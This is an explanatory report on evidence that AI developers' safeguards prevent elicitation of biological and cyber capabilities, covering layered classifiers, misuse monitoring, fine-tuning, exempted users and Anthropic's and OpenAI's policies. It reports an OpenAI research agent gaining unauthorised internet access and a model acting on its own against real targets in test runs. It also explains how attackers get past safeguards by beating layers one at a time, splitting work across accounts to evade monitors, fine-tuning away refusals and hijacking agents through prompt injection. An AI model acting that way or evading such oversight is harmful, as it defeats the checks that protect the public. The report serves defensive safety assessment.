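A developer can measure how often two layers miss the same attacks by recording both layers' verdicts on every test attack, including attacks that one layer has already blocked. Suppose each layer misses 100 of 10,000 attacks. If their misses were independent, both would miss about one attack. If both miss eleven, the correlation between their misses is about 0.1. The test needs attacks that people developed against the whole system, because real attackers will look for attacks that get past every layer.

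Developers have a reason not to tell users which layer blocked a request. Someone who knows can work on one layer at a time, so the numbers of attempts needed for each layer add instead of multiplying. If each of two layers took 100 attempts to beat, that person would need about 200 attempts, compared with about 10,000 for someone who had to beat both at once by chance.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

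One layer can nearly disappear without changing the results for the whole system. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, which the biosecurity organization published on December 2, 2026, describes such a case. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on October 26, three weeks before its release, and suggested ways to get the best performance from it, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

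SecureBio tested several variants of the same model. One had its trained refusals but no biological classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the "railfree" variant as a helpful-only model, with neither classifiers nor trained refusals. Other variants had all the safeguards ordinary customers would face.

In tests without classifiers, the model was highly capable but not clearly better at biology than earlier models. SecureBio obtained the virology score of about 61 percent by testing the early variant with classifiers off. The variant scored about the same on a newer version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts, and both scores were about three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's. The variant improved slightly on a test about human pathogens but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology and highly specialized biological knowledge. These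 scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure what it knows rather than what a customer can get from it.

SecureBio also gave the railfree variant longer tasks. One benchmark requires an agent to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers. The variant scored between 77.9 and 106.6 percent across the tasks, exceeding the published results on some. The other benchmark measures whether an agent can defeat the checks that DNA manufacturers use to detect dangerous sequences in orders. The variant scored 69.8 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for the railfree version of GPT-6 Astra.

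SecureBio gave the screening benchmark to the variants with safeguards. With classifiers off, the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1 percent of the requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. The variant sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and went on helping, and SecureBio warned that such help could carry over to dangerous sequences.

SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated variants on November 6, and the one with classifiers off refused every request in the benchmark. Throughout testing, the classifiers blocked every request to the variants with full safeguards.

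A tester with access only to the complete system would therefore have recorded 100 percent refusals both before and after the repair, but the two systems would have behaved very differently if the classifiers had failed. If the classifiers missed 1 percent of such requests and the early model refused 2.1 percent of those, about 0.98 percent of all such requests would have succeeded, so the model's own refusals would have added almost nothing. A model's own refusals matter most when a jailbreak gets past the classifiers or when OpenAI turns them off for an approved customer.

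The repair needs a separate check because OpenAI knew which benchmark had exposed the problem. A perfect score on that benchmark is weaker evidence than a perfect score on dangerous requests that OpenAI did not know about. SecureBio's assessment also included a broader refusal benchmark and questioning by its own virologists, which are better suited to showing whether a repair works more widely.

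Testing each layer alone is not enough. The Frontier Model Forum notes that components that work correctly in isolation can still have weaknesses in combination. For example, a developer might test a classifier on complete answers and then connect it to a system that sends answers to the user in pieces. A developer therefore needs results for the whole system and for the system with each layer switched off in turn.

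### Finding ten attackers among ten million users

Monitoring has a different weakness. Almost all users are harmless, so even an accurate monitor can flag far more harmless users than attackers. Suppose a service has 10 million users, ten of whom are planning a serious attack, and its monitor flags 99 percent of the attackers and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag about ten attackers and 10,000 harmless users, so a flagged user has about a one-in-1,000 chance of being an attacker.

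If the developer banned everyone it flagged, it would ban 10,000 customers to stop ten people. A second check that recognizes 95 percent of the attackers and clears 99 percent of the harmless users would leave about nine attackers and 100 harmless users flagged. But this works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If the first check flags a harmless virologist's questions, the second may flag them too.

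A monitor that misses most individual exchanges with an attacker can still be very good at detecting one who needs many exchanges. If each exchange independently has a 10 percent chance of raising a flag, the chance that an attacker goes unflagged through 50 exchanges is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Like Anthropic, OpenAI expected a biological weapon to take weeks or months of work with a model, so it designed its monitoring to look for patterns of prolonged misuse, according to the nonprofit NTI.

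False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each exchange with a harmless user has a 0.1 percent chance of raising a flag, and everyone has 50 exchanges, about 4.9 percent of harmless users, or 488,000 people, will be flagged at least once. The developer can reduce this number by acting only on users with several flags, but that makes it easier for attackers to hide by dividing their work among accounts.

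| Rule over 50 exchanges | Attackers found, of 10 | Harmless users flagged, of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough | 9.9 | 488,000 |
| Three flags needed | 8.9 | 190 |
| Three flags needed, and each attacker uses ten accounts | 0.8 | 190 |

Requiring three flags helps greatly as long as each attacker uses one account. If attackers divide their 50 exchanges evenly among ten accounts, few accounts collect three flags, and the monitor detects fewer than one attacker in ten. If one flag were enough, the monitor would still almost certainly flag at least one of an attacker's accounts, but the attacker could continue with the rest. The developer can restore the better result only by linking the accounts, for example through payment details or identity checks. Any claim about prolonged misuse therefore depends on OpenAI's ability to combine signals across accounts.

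The calculation also assumes that flags are independent and that every attacker is equally easy to detect. Suppose a fifth of attackers use a method that lowers their chance of being flagged to 0.5 percent per exchange. About 78 percent of that group would raise no flags in 50 exchanges, and neither would 16 percent of all attackers, compared with 0.5 percent in the simple calculation. The calculation likewise assumes that all harmless users are equally likely to be flagged. If 1,000 of them were researchers whose work raised flags as often as attackers do in the simple calculation, the three-flag rule would select about 890 of them.

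Finally, detection takes time. If a monitor has a 10 percent chance of flagging each exchange, the first flag comes on average at the tenth exchange, when the attacker may already have nine useful answers. This may be early enough to disrupt a project that needs 50 answers, but the monitor has only a 10 percent chance of flagging an attack that needs one.

### What monitoring costs and requires

Monitoring requires computing power and people to review the flags. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's internal research monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors, and that staff have 30 minutes to prove that a high-priority alert is false before they must pause the work. If each of the 10,000 false flags in the first example took 30 minutes to check, reviewing them all would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work for one person.

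A developer with too few reviewers can raise the threshold for a flag, but the monitor will then miss more attackers. A detection rate therefore means little unless the developer measured it at the threshold it uses in practice. AI can do much of the reviewing, though a reviewer built from the same model as the monitor may make the same mistakes.

Even close monitoring leaves a delay. In OpenAI's September breach, a research agent gained limited internet access. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞. A customer with a working jailbreak could collect many answers in that time.

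Later review also requires records. Anthropic originally retained every customer's Fable 5 conversations for 30 days and did not offer zero data retention, in which the provider stores no copy of a customer's conversations. Business customers objected, and Anthropic changed the policy less than three months later, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported.

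Eligible businesses can now use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for a limited time. Anthropic plans to move these businesses to its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program, in which the data stay on the customer's own servers or with certain cloud providers. Until then, Anthropic applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, but it cannot review stored conversations for these customers.

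Evidence about Anthropic's classifiers still applies to businesses with zero data retention, but evidence about its later review of conversations does not. If someone misused an employee's account at such a business, Anthropic could not go back through the conversations to find out what the person had obtained. Businesses that have passed a check may be less likely to include attackers, but the developer has to support that claim about who has access separately.

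A 30-day retention period can also be too short. If a developer learns of a jailbreak 40 days after somebody first used it, the first conversations may be gone. An attacker who asks three questions a week would leave only about 13 in the records at any time. The developer could keep a count of each user's flags for longer than the conversations, which would preserve some of the pattern while intruding less on privacy.

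OpenAI has announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and answers. To support a safety claim with it, OpenAI would need to show that it detects misuse that develops slowly about as well as a review of stored conversations does. The company now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Anyone making a claim that depends on monitoring has to specify which uses are not monitored.

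Monitoring and blocking also burden harmless users, who may lose an answer, an account or some privacy. Developers respond by loosening their safeguards after release, as Anthropic did when it narrowed the safety margin around Fable 5. An assurance based on the safeguards at launch may then no longer apply to the current system.

### Why the claim expires

Model reports usually describe safeguards at or just before release. To see what happens afterward, SecureBio began in October 2026 to repeat a benchmark called BioTIER on a range of models. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 prompts written by specialists and sorted into three groups. The first covers the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. The second covers topics that should be open only to verified researchers, and the third covers harmless biology, including questions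 close to the boundary, that everyone should be able to ask about. One score measures how often a model refuses prompts from the first two groups, and another measures how often it answers prompts from the third.

While preparing the benchmark, SecureBio had already retested one leading model from each of four developers and found large changes, in both directions, in how often they refused risky prompts. Refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 46 to 74 percent. At first the model itself refused the requests, but later the API blocked almost all the refused prompts. SecureBio inferred that Google had added or tightened a classifier.

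The regular tests soon found more changes. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 percent of the harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7 percent on November 5, but it still refused about 99 percent of the risky ones. Anthropic said a few days later that it had further reduced its classifiers' false positives. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5 percent of risky prompts in early October but only about 80 percent a month later. Most of the other models changed little.

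Grok's lower score weakens any safety claim that depended on the earlier rate. Opus 5.5 became more useful with no visible loss of protection against the risky prompts, but Anthropic's tests of the old classifier do not show how well the new one resists jailbreaks. BioTIER cannot measure this either, because its prompts are fixed, so a steady score is only limited evidence that a model's safeguards are as strong as before.

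SecureBio could attribute the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to safeguards outside the models because API blocks look different from model refusals. Knowing which layer stopped a request could also help an attacker work on one layer at a time. A developer that hides this information from ordinary users should still give it to trusted testers, who otherwise could not tell which layer had changed.

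A claim can also become false while the safeguards stay exactly the same. Attackers share methods, automated attacks get cheaper, and new tools let users do more with the same model. The developer should therefore give the claim an expiry date and reopen it earlier if any of the following happens:

- The developer changes the model, even under the same name. Probes may need retraining, and refusals may have weakened, as they did in the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.
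- The developer changes a classifier, its threshold or the topics it covers. This includes changes meant only to reduce false positives.
- Users get new tools, longer agent runs or the ability to train the model further.
- More customers become exempt from classifiers, logging or review.
- Somebody reports or publishes a jailbreak, or investigators find a group of accounts engaged in the same misuse.
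- A repeated test such as BioTIER moves by more than the developer said in advance it would accept.
- New elicitation methods reveal a capability that the original tests missed.
- Someone steals the weights, or a shared component fails and takes several layers with it.

Some of these events require only a limited retest. If a developer loosens a biology classifier, for example, it should repeat the biology attacks and remeasure how often the classifier and the model's refusals fail together. Its cyber results may still be valid. Retesting does not help against a stolen copy of the weights. For a newly published jailbreak, the developer also needs to know how many people used it before the repair, which it can learn only if it kept the records.

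## Fine-tuning and exempted users

Evidence from the ordinary chat interface covers only that interface. Developers usually offer the same model in other ways, and some of these remove a safeguard that the evidence depended on.

| Form of access | What changes | What the developer would have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The customer uses a retrained copy, which may refuse less | Tuned copies, or a worst case that covers them all |
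| Exemption for vetted users | The user faces fewer classifiers, or none | Who gets the exemption, and who else could use it |
| Resale through a cloud company | Another company may run the accounts and logs | The safeguards as they work on that company's service |
| No-logging contract | Nobody can review past conversations | The real-time safeguards alone |
| Agent tools | The model acts as well as answers | What the model does during long tasks |
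| Detailed outputs, such as the probability of each word fragment | A failed attempt gives the user more information | Attacks by people who have that information |

Anthropic offers Fable 5 on its own platform and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For a few days after launch, a bug made one of the model's protections less effective on one of the services that offered it, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report. A red team that tested only the other services would have missed the bug.

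Agent tools allow a model to cause harm itself instead of telling a user how. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with live internet access and without their normal safeguards. According to rud.is, a model acted on its own against real targets in ten of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Ordinary customers don't get models with those safeguards removed, so the runs don't measure how well the API's safeguards work. But a developer that had tested only written answers would have no evidence about whether its model could take such actions.

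### Fine-tuning through an API

A customer fine-tunes a model through an API by uploading example requests paired with the answers it wants. The developer trains a private copy of the model on these examples, and the customer then sends its requests to that copy. Research summarized by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that such training can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples look harmless.

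Suppose an API's classifiers miss 1 percent of dangerous requests and the ordinary model refuses 90 percent of the requests they miss. One dangerous request in 1,000 then succeeds. If a fine-tuned copy refuses none of them, one in 100 succeeds, so tests of the ordinary model would understate the success rate by a factor of ten.

The developer can try to prevent this by screening the training data. Microsoft does so for the models it hosts, and stops the training if it finds harmful content above a set severity. Screening catches openly harmful examples, but *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker's data may look completely innocent. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how good a screen is. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer on OpenAI's forum reported that the company had blocked a training file even though its public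 moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. The screen may have been stricter than the public tool, or it may have rejected the file by mistake.

The developer can also test each tuned copy. Microsoft checks a copy for harmful answers before the customer can use it, and OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. However, a copy may behave well in the test but misbehave under conditions the customer knows. Test results are also noisy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) finds that, across 150 saved versions of tuned models, safety scores can change substantially with training details such as the random seed. If an unsafe copy has a 10 percent chance of passing, a customer who submits ten independently trained copies has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through. The developer should therefore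 count a customer's failed copies as well as test the latest one.

The test may also change. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reported that a model trained on the same data with the same settings as an earlier copy failed a check that copy had passed. A reply on the forum said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

Classifiers that run outside the tuned model are the strongest of these measures, because the customer's training does not change them. But the developer has usually tested them on the ordinary model's answers, and a tuned copy may answer differently. Probes may also need retraining for each tuned copy. To claim that the classifiers are enough, the developer would have to try to get dangerous answers past them using a copy of the model that refuses nothing.

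Finally, the developer can limit who may fine-tune and on which models. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to train new ones. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's notice gives no reason, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI considered the fine-tuned models dangerous.

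Until January, the limit depends on how recently a customer used the service, which shows little about the customer's intentions. The limit also may not apply on other services. In February 2026, Microsoft announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026) that current customers could continue to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on its own service. Restricting fine-tuning to older models like these is a good safeguard only if they would remain too weak to be dangerous after fine-tuning.

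### Training the model for the worst case

A developer can fine-tune its own model toward the dangerous task to check whether customers could elicit the capability that way. If its best effort stays below the danger threshold, customers' fine-tuned versions probably will too, so the developer does not have to test each one separately.

In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. It then trained the model to be as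 capable as possible in biology, giving it a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using practice challenges.

OpenAI compared the tuned model with o3, which it had rated below "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, the tuned model scored one point above o3 on one internal test and below it on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In outside tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was weaker than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the tuned model did not reach High capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

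The study is much better evidence than a count of refusals by the released model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. Some of the training data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have, so the result probably overstates what a novice could do. It may understate what a state could do with better data, or what anyone could do with later training methods. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI's rating of o3. If OpenAI underestimated how dangerous o3 was, a model that performed about as well might be dangerous too.

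Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from other companies. They found that it added little, if anything, to the biological help already available. They had not given the other models the same training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

A similar study of an API model could support the claim that the capability is absent from every tuned copy. API customers would have less freedom than the study's attacker, because the developer chooses the training method and can reject the data. But such a study cannot help a developer whose model is dangerous without extra training, as GPT-6 Astra is in cybersecurity. That developer would have to show that its classifiers still work on a copy tuned as far as a customer's access allows.

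### Vetted users and Mythos 5

Developers exempt some users from safeguards because the safeguards block legitimate work. In cybersecurity, for example, a professional testing a client's defenses does much the same things as an attacker. Anthropic wrote that the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier usually can't verify either from the text of a request.

Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, is the clearest case of a model with exempted users. The partners who have it belong to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing critical software. A partner's employee could simply ask for help that a Fable 5 user could get only with a jailbreak. The claim about Mythos 5 is that the people with access will not misuse it, and the evidence for that has to come from identity checks and contracts.

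In its 2024 plans, Anthropic called vetting partners a "compensating control" for relaxed safeguards. It planned to judge how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its intended use would be. By May 2025, Anthropic was manually vetting the users it exempted from its biological classifiers, checking whether the organization was legitimate, whether it complied with company policies and how well it protected information. In July 2026, Anthropic said it expected Fable 5 to block high-risk security work until the company had better controls for limiting access to "known good actors". Anthropic evidently did not think its identity checks were ready for wider use.

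Approving an organization does not mean checking everyone in it. If 100 approved organizations each give 50 people access, and one in 10,000 such people would misuse it, the chance that at least one of the 5,000 would do so is about 39 percent. A contract gives the organization a reason to supervise its staff, but it does not stop someone who has stolen an account. rud.is reported that Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and that it caught several only by looking across many requests. An exempted customer with a no-logging contract would have neither the classifiers nor that kind of review, so a developer should be very reluctant to grant the same customer both an exemption and a no-logging contract.

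An outsider might also hijack an exempted customer's AI agent through prompt injection, planting instructions in material that the agent will read. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this would give meaningful help with biological weapons. One reason it gives is that anyone who could reliably hijack agents could make money by using them for ordinary work, and no large operation of that kind is known. The lack of known operations is reasonable evidence against large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence against an attacker who needs only a few answers, because a small operation could go unnoticed.

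### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic exempted some users by mistake. In a Risk Report on August 14, 2026, it disclosed that its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer.

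Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Many could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

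The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about red-teamers, whose job would have been good cover for an attacker. If staff drew the 30 transcripts from the 378 that the model had flagged, those 378 could still include about 35 concerning ones, even though staff found none in the 30. The review also depends on Claude Sonnet 5 having recognized what mattered, including any project that someone had split across several harmless-looking conversations.

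The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report and rated the risk very low without considering the contractor platforms. The August report revised the February rating to low. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic closed the gap in April. That month, it learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. The Next Web reported that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw that day. Nobody obtained model weights or customer data.

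Neither failure involved a jailbreak or the public API, so Anthropic's tests of the public API could have been accurate and still missed both. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that when somebody claims to have got past the classifiers, there is a good chance they went around them. A developer can check for unprotected routes with little effort by listing every route to the model and regularly sending a request that the classifiers should block through each one. It should record the results separately from the classifiers, so that one wrong setting cannot disable both the classifiers and the record that they are off.

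### Stolen weights and open models

A claim that a dangerous capability cannot be elicited through an API can remain true but protect no one if the weights are stolen, because the thief can run the model without its classifiers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) therefore recommends that developers make a strong argument about theft of the weights as well as use of their products.

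Anthropic's current security measures are meant to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says no leading developer can yet stop them. Such states could steal the weights and bypass the API, so evidence about the API cannot show that they will be unable to use the model. A claim that novices cannot elicit the capability would still hold if a state stole the weights and kept them secret, but not if the weights ended up online.

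Better safeguards on an API may make theft of the model's weights more likely. According to rud.is, Anthropic is concerned that stricter customer checks and other protections make the weights more attractive to steal, because unrestricted answers become harder to get by other means.

Attackers can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. To make this harder, Anthropic shortens and paraphrases some of its models' written reasoning. In the company's tests, this clearly reduced how much a copying model improved at coding and cyberattacks, but the results in biology were mixed. The defenses applied only to Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

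The claim also loses its practical value if another company publishes the weights of a comparable model, because attackers can use that one instead. The rud.is post argues that this has already happened with GLM 5.3, which it considers as capable as Mythos 5, but it cites no tests. A fair comparison would give both models the same dangerous tasks after equally thorough training, unlike OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with its rivals. It would also need to compare them task by task. In Anthropic's tests, the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, but that does not justify removing safeguards against attacks that only Mythos 5 can carry out.

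## How company frameworks and laws treat the claim

The main company frameworks and laws require less than proof that users cannot elicit a dangerous capability. For example, a developer may have to give a strong argument that jailbreaking is difficult, or publish an account of how it manages the risk. The frameworks and laws differ in which attackers they cover, what evidence they accept, who judges it and what happens if the evidence is insufficient.

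The company frameworks are voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act are partly based on them.

### Anthropic's standard of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy called for safeguards that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's weapons-related capabilities. To show that it had them, Anthropic had to meet seven criteria:

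1. Threat modeling: make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways an attacker could misuse the model catastrophically.
2. Defense in depth: build several layers, each meant to catch what earlier ones miss.
3. Red-teaming: show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently.
4. Rapid remediation: find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to cause catastrophic harm.
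5. Monitoring: specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is still acceptable.
6. Trusted users: give equal assurance by other means where it relaxes the safeguards.
7. Third-party environments: document how the model meets the other criteria on partners' systems.

The third criterion is the closest to a claim about elicitation, but it could still be met even if an attacker succeeded. It covers only information that attackers can get consistently and that increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm far more than other available tools do. An excellent answer that an attacker got only once would probably not count. The criterion combines the claim that the capability is too hard to elicit with a weak form of the claim that it gives attackers no added help.

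Anthropic still had to decide what "robust" meant. It said it could not set a numerical target, because nobody had solid real-world statistics on weapons made with AI's help. It interpreted the standard as a duty to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected a stricter reading, under which the safeguards would have to be 100 percent effective. The policy also required monitoring and quick repairs, which would have little purpose if the safeguards were never supposed to fail. Anthropic's reading is fair, but it leaves open how much failure is acceptable.

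Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on 10 to 20% of days or fewer. Ten percent is about 36 days a year. The longest time a jailbreak stays available before it is fixed matters more than the yearly total. A novice who needed help on 30 different days could finish in a month if a single jailbreak lasted 36 days. If the 36 days were instead split among twelve three-day jailbreaks, the novice would have to find ten of them in time, and the project would take most of a year.

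The number was a forecast. Anthropic wrote that it would consider costly fixes if such jailbreaks turned out to be available far more often than forecast, but it named no level at which it would withdraw the model. The published report lists what the company would watch, such as markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials of exempted customers. It gives no cutoffs, although the fifth criterion asked for evidence specified in advance. If a change could materially weaken the argument, the official in charge of the policy would investigate and act within 30 days.

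The forecast relied partly on tests of earlier classifiers. In the public challenge of February 2025, 339 people got past the first question. Four of them answered all eight, taking at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Anthropic used a similar figure to judge whether its bounties were high enough. For 50 hours of work, the top reward of $26,000 came to $520 an hour. The classifiers it released were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned they might be easier to beat.

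The company also ran automated attacks on the version it planned to release. That version blocked 99.7 percent of 10,000 examples, but the examples were variations on only 25 questions. If each question had 400 variations and the 30 or so successful attacks all concerned the same question, the success rate on that question would be 7.5 percent. The attacks also used known methods, so the test gives little information about new ones.

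In another experiment, Anthropic tested whether it could repair its classifiers. It trained them on attacks from the first half of an earlier red-teaming exercise and tested them on attacks from the second half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11 to 0.53 percent, though false alarms on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes. This is good evidence that Anthropic can quickly block variations of a known method, but it does not show how quickly the company learns of a method.

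Outsiders could not check two of the seven criteria at all, because Anthropic kept the details of its threat models and its documentation of partners' systems internal. The report also said that periods without working classifiers should be rare, but the eleven-month gap on the contractor platforms began that same month.

### What Anthropic's policy asks for now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for arguments instead of fixed lists of controls, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

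The first threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. This will probably require a strong case that the safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". That standard still allows for some jailbreaks, such as an unreliable one that works on one request in ten, or an unsustainable one that the developer fixes in two days. Either could be enough for an attacker who needs a single answer.

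The policy sets a higher bar for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Even a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent doctorates from leading universities should be unlikely to jailbreak such a model reliably. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, the argument must also cover groups backed by the most powerful states and the developer's own staff, including its chief executive.

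None of the policy's thresholds specifically covers cyberattacks, although Fable 5's cyber safeguards led to its suspension. Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale and its list of blocked uses give customers a better idea of how hard those safeguards should be to beat.

The arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic separates from its own plans and does not promise to follow unconditionally. For known weapons, it expects to meet the recommendation continuously but says it cannot make guarantees about a changing landscape with "continually adaptive attackers". For new weapons, it does not say that it expects to meet the recommendation, but it promises protections at least as strong as those of 2025, applied to a wider range of uses.

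That omission matters because the two kinds of attackers have very different resources. A team with $5 million could buy about 9,600 hours of work at the $520 an hour that Anthropic calculated for its bounty. That is about 190 times what the successful participants in the 2025 challenge needed on average. Evidence that was reasonable for a novice with little money cannot meet the higher standard.

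To test against stronger attackers, Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the combined abilities of its hundreds of bounty participants, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It declared the goal complete on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The company hopes this approach can also keep it ahead of state-sponsored attackers. Matching hundreds of people is a demanding test, but Anthropic made the comparison itself, and the result only shows how the system compares with those people, while a state could assemble a team with different skills.

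In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI. It dropped that general commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe.

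The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections. Applying either commitment requires knowing what competitors are doing in private, and Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

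### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models. The report describes the evidence and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and explains why the benefits justify it. If a model poses a significant risk, Anthropic has to say so even if rival models would pose much the same risk without it. This partly addresses the problem of the moving baseline, because the company cannot dismiss a growing risk by comparing its model only with rival models.

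Anthropic's February 2026 report had a section on the availability and repair of highly effective universal jailbreaks, the same quantity the company had forecast in 2025. Readers comparing successive reports also have to check whether the standard has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

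Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight duties. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what other developers' models already make possible, the board and the trust must also approve. This is a useful check because competitive pressure gives a company a reason to make that argument.

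Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The trust can also request a review at any time. If no model had crossed the threshold and the trust had not requested a review, the company could publish a heavily redacted argument about biological weapons without having to get an outside review.

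When a review takes place, the reviewing organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it sees everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. It publishes its findings, including whether any redaction matters to its disagreements with the company. Anthropic hopes to make such reviews a regular practice but says no established organizations or procedures exist for them yet.

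METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but disagrees on one point, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR worked from a private version of the report and other internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. The same arrangement would suit an argument about jailbreaks, but this review covered only automated research. It appeared almost four months after the date it describes, which is a long time for a claim about safeguards that may change within days.

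Anthropic must also give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

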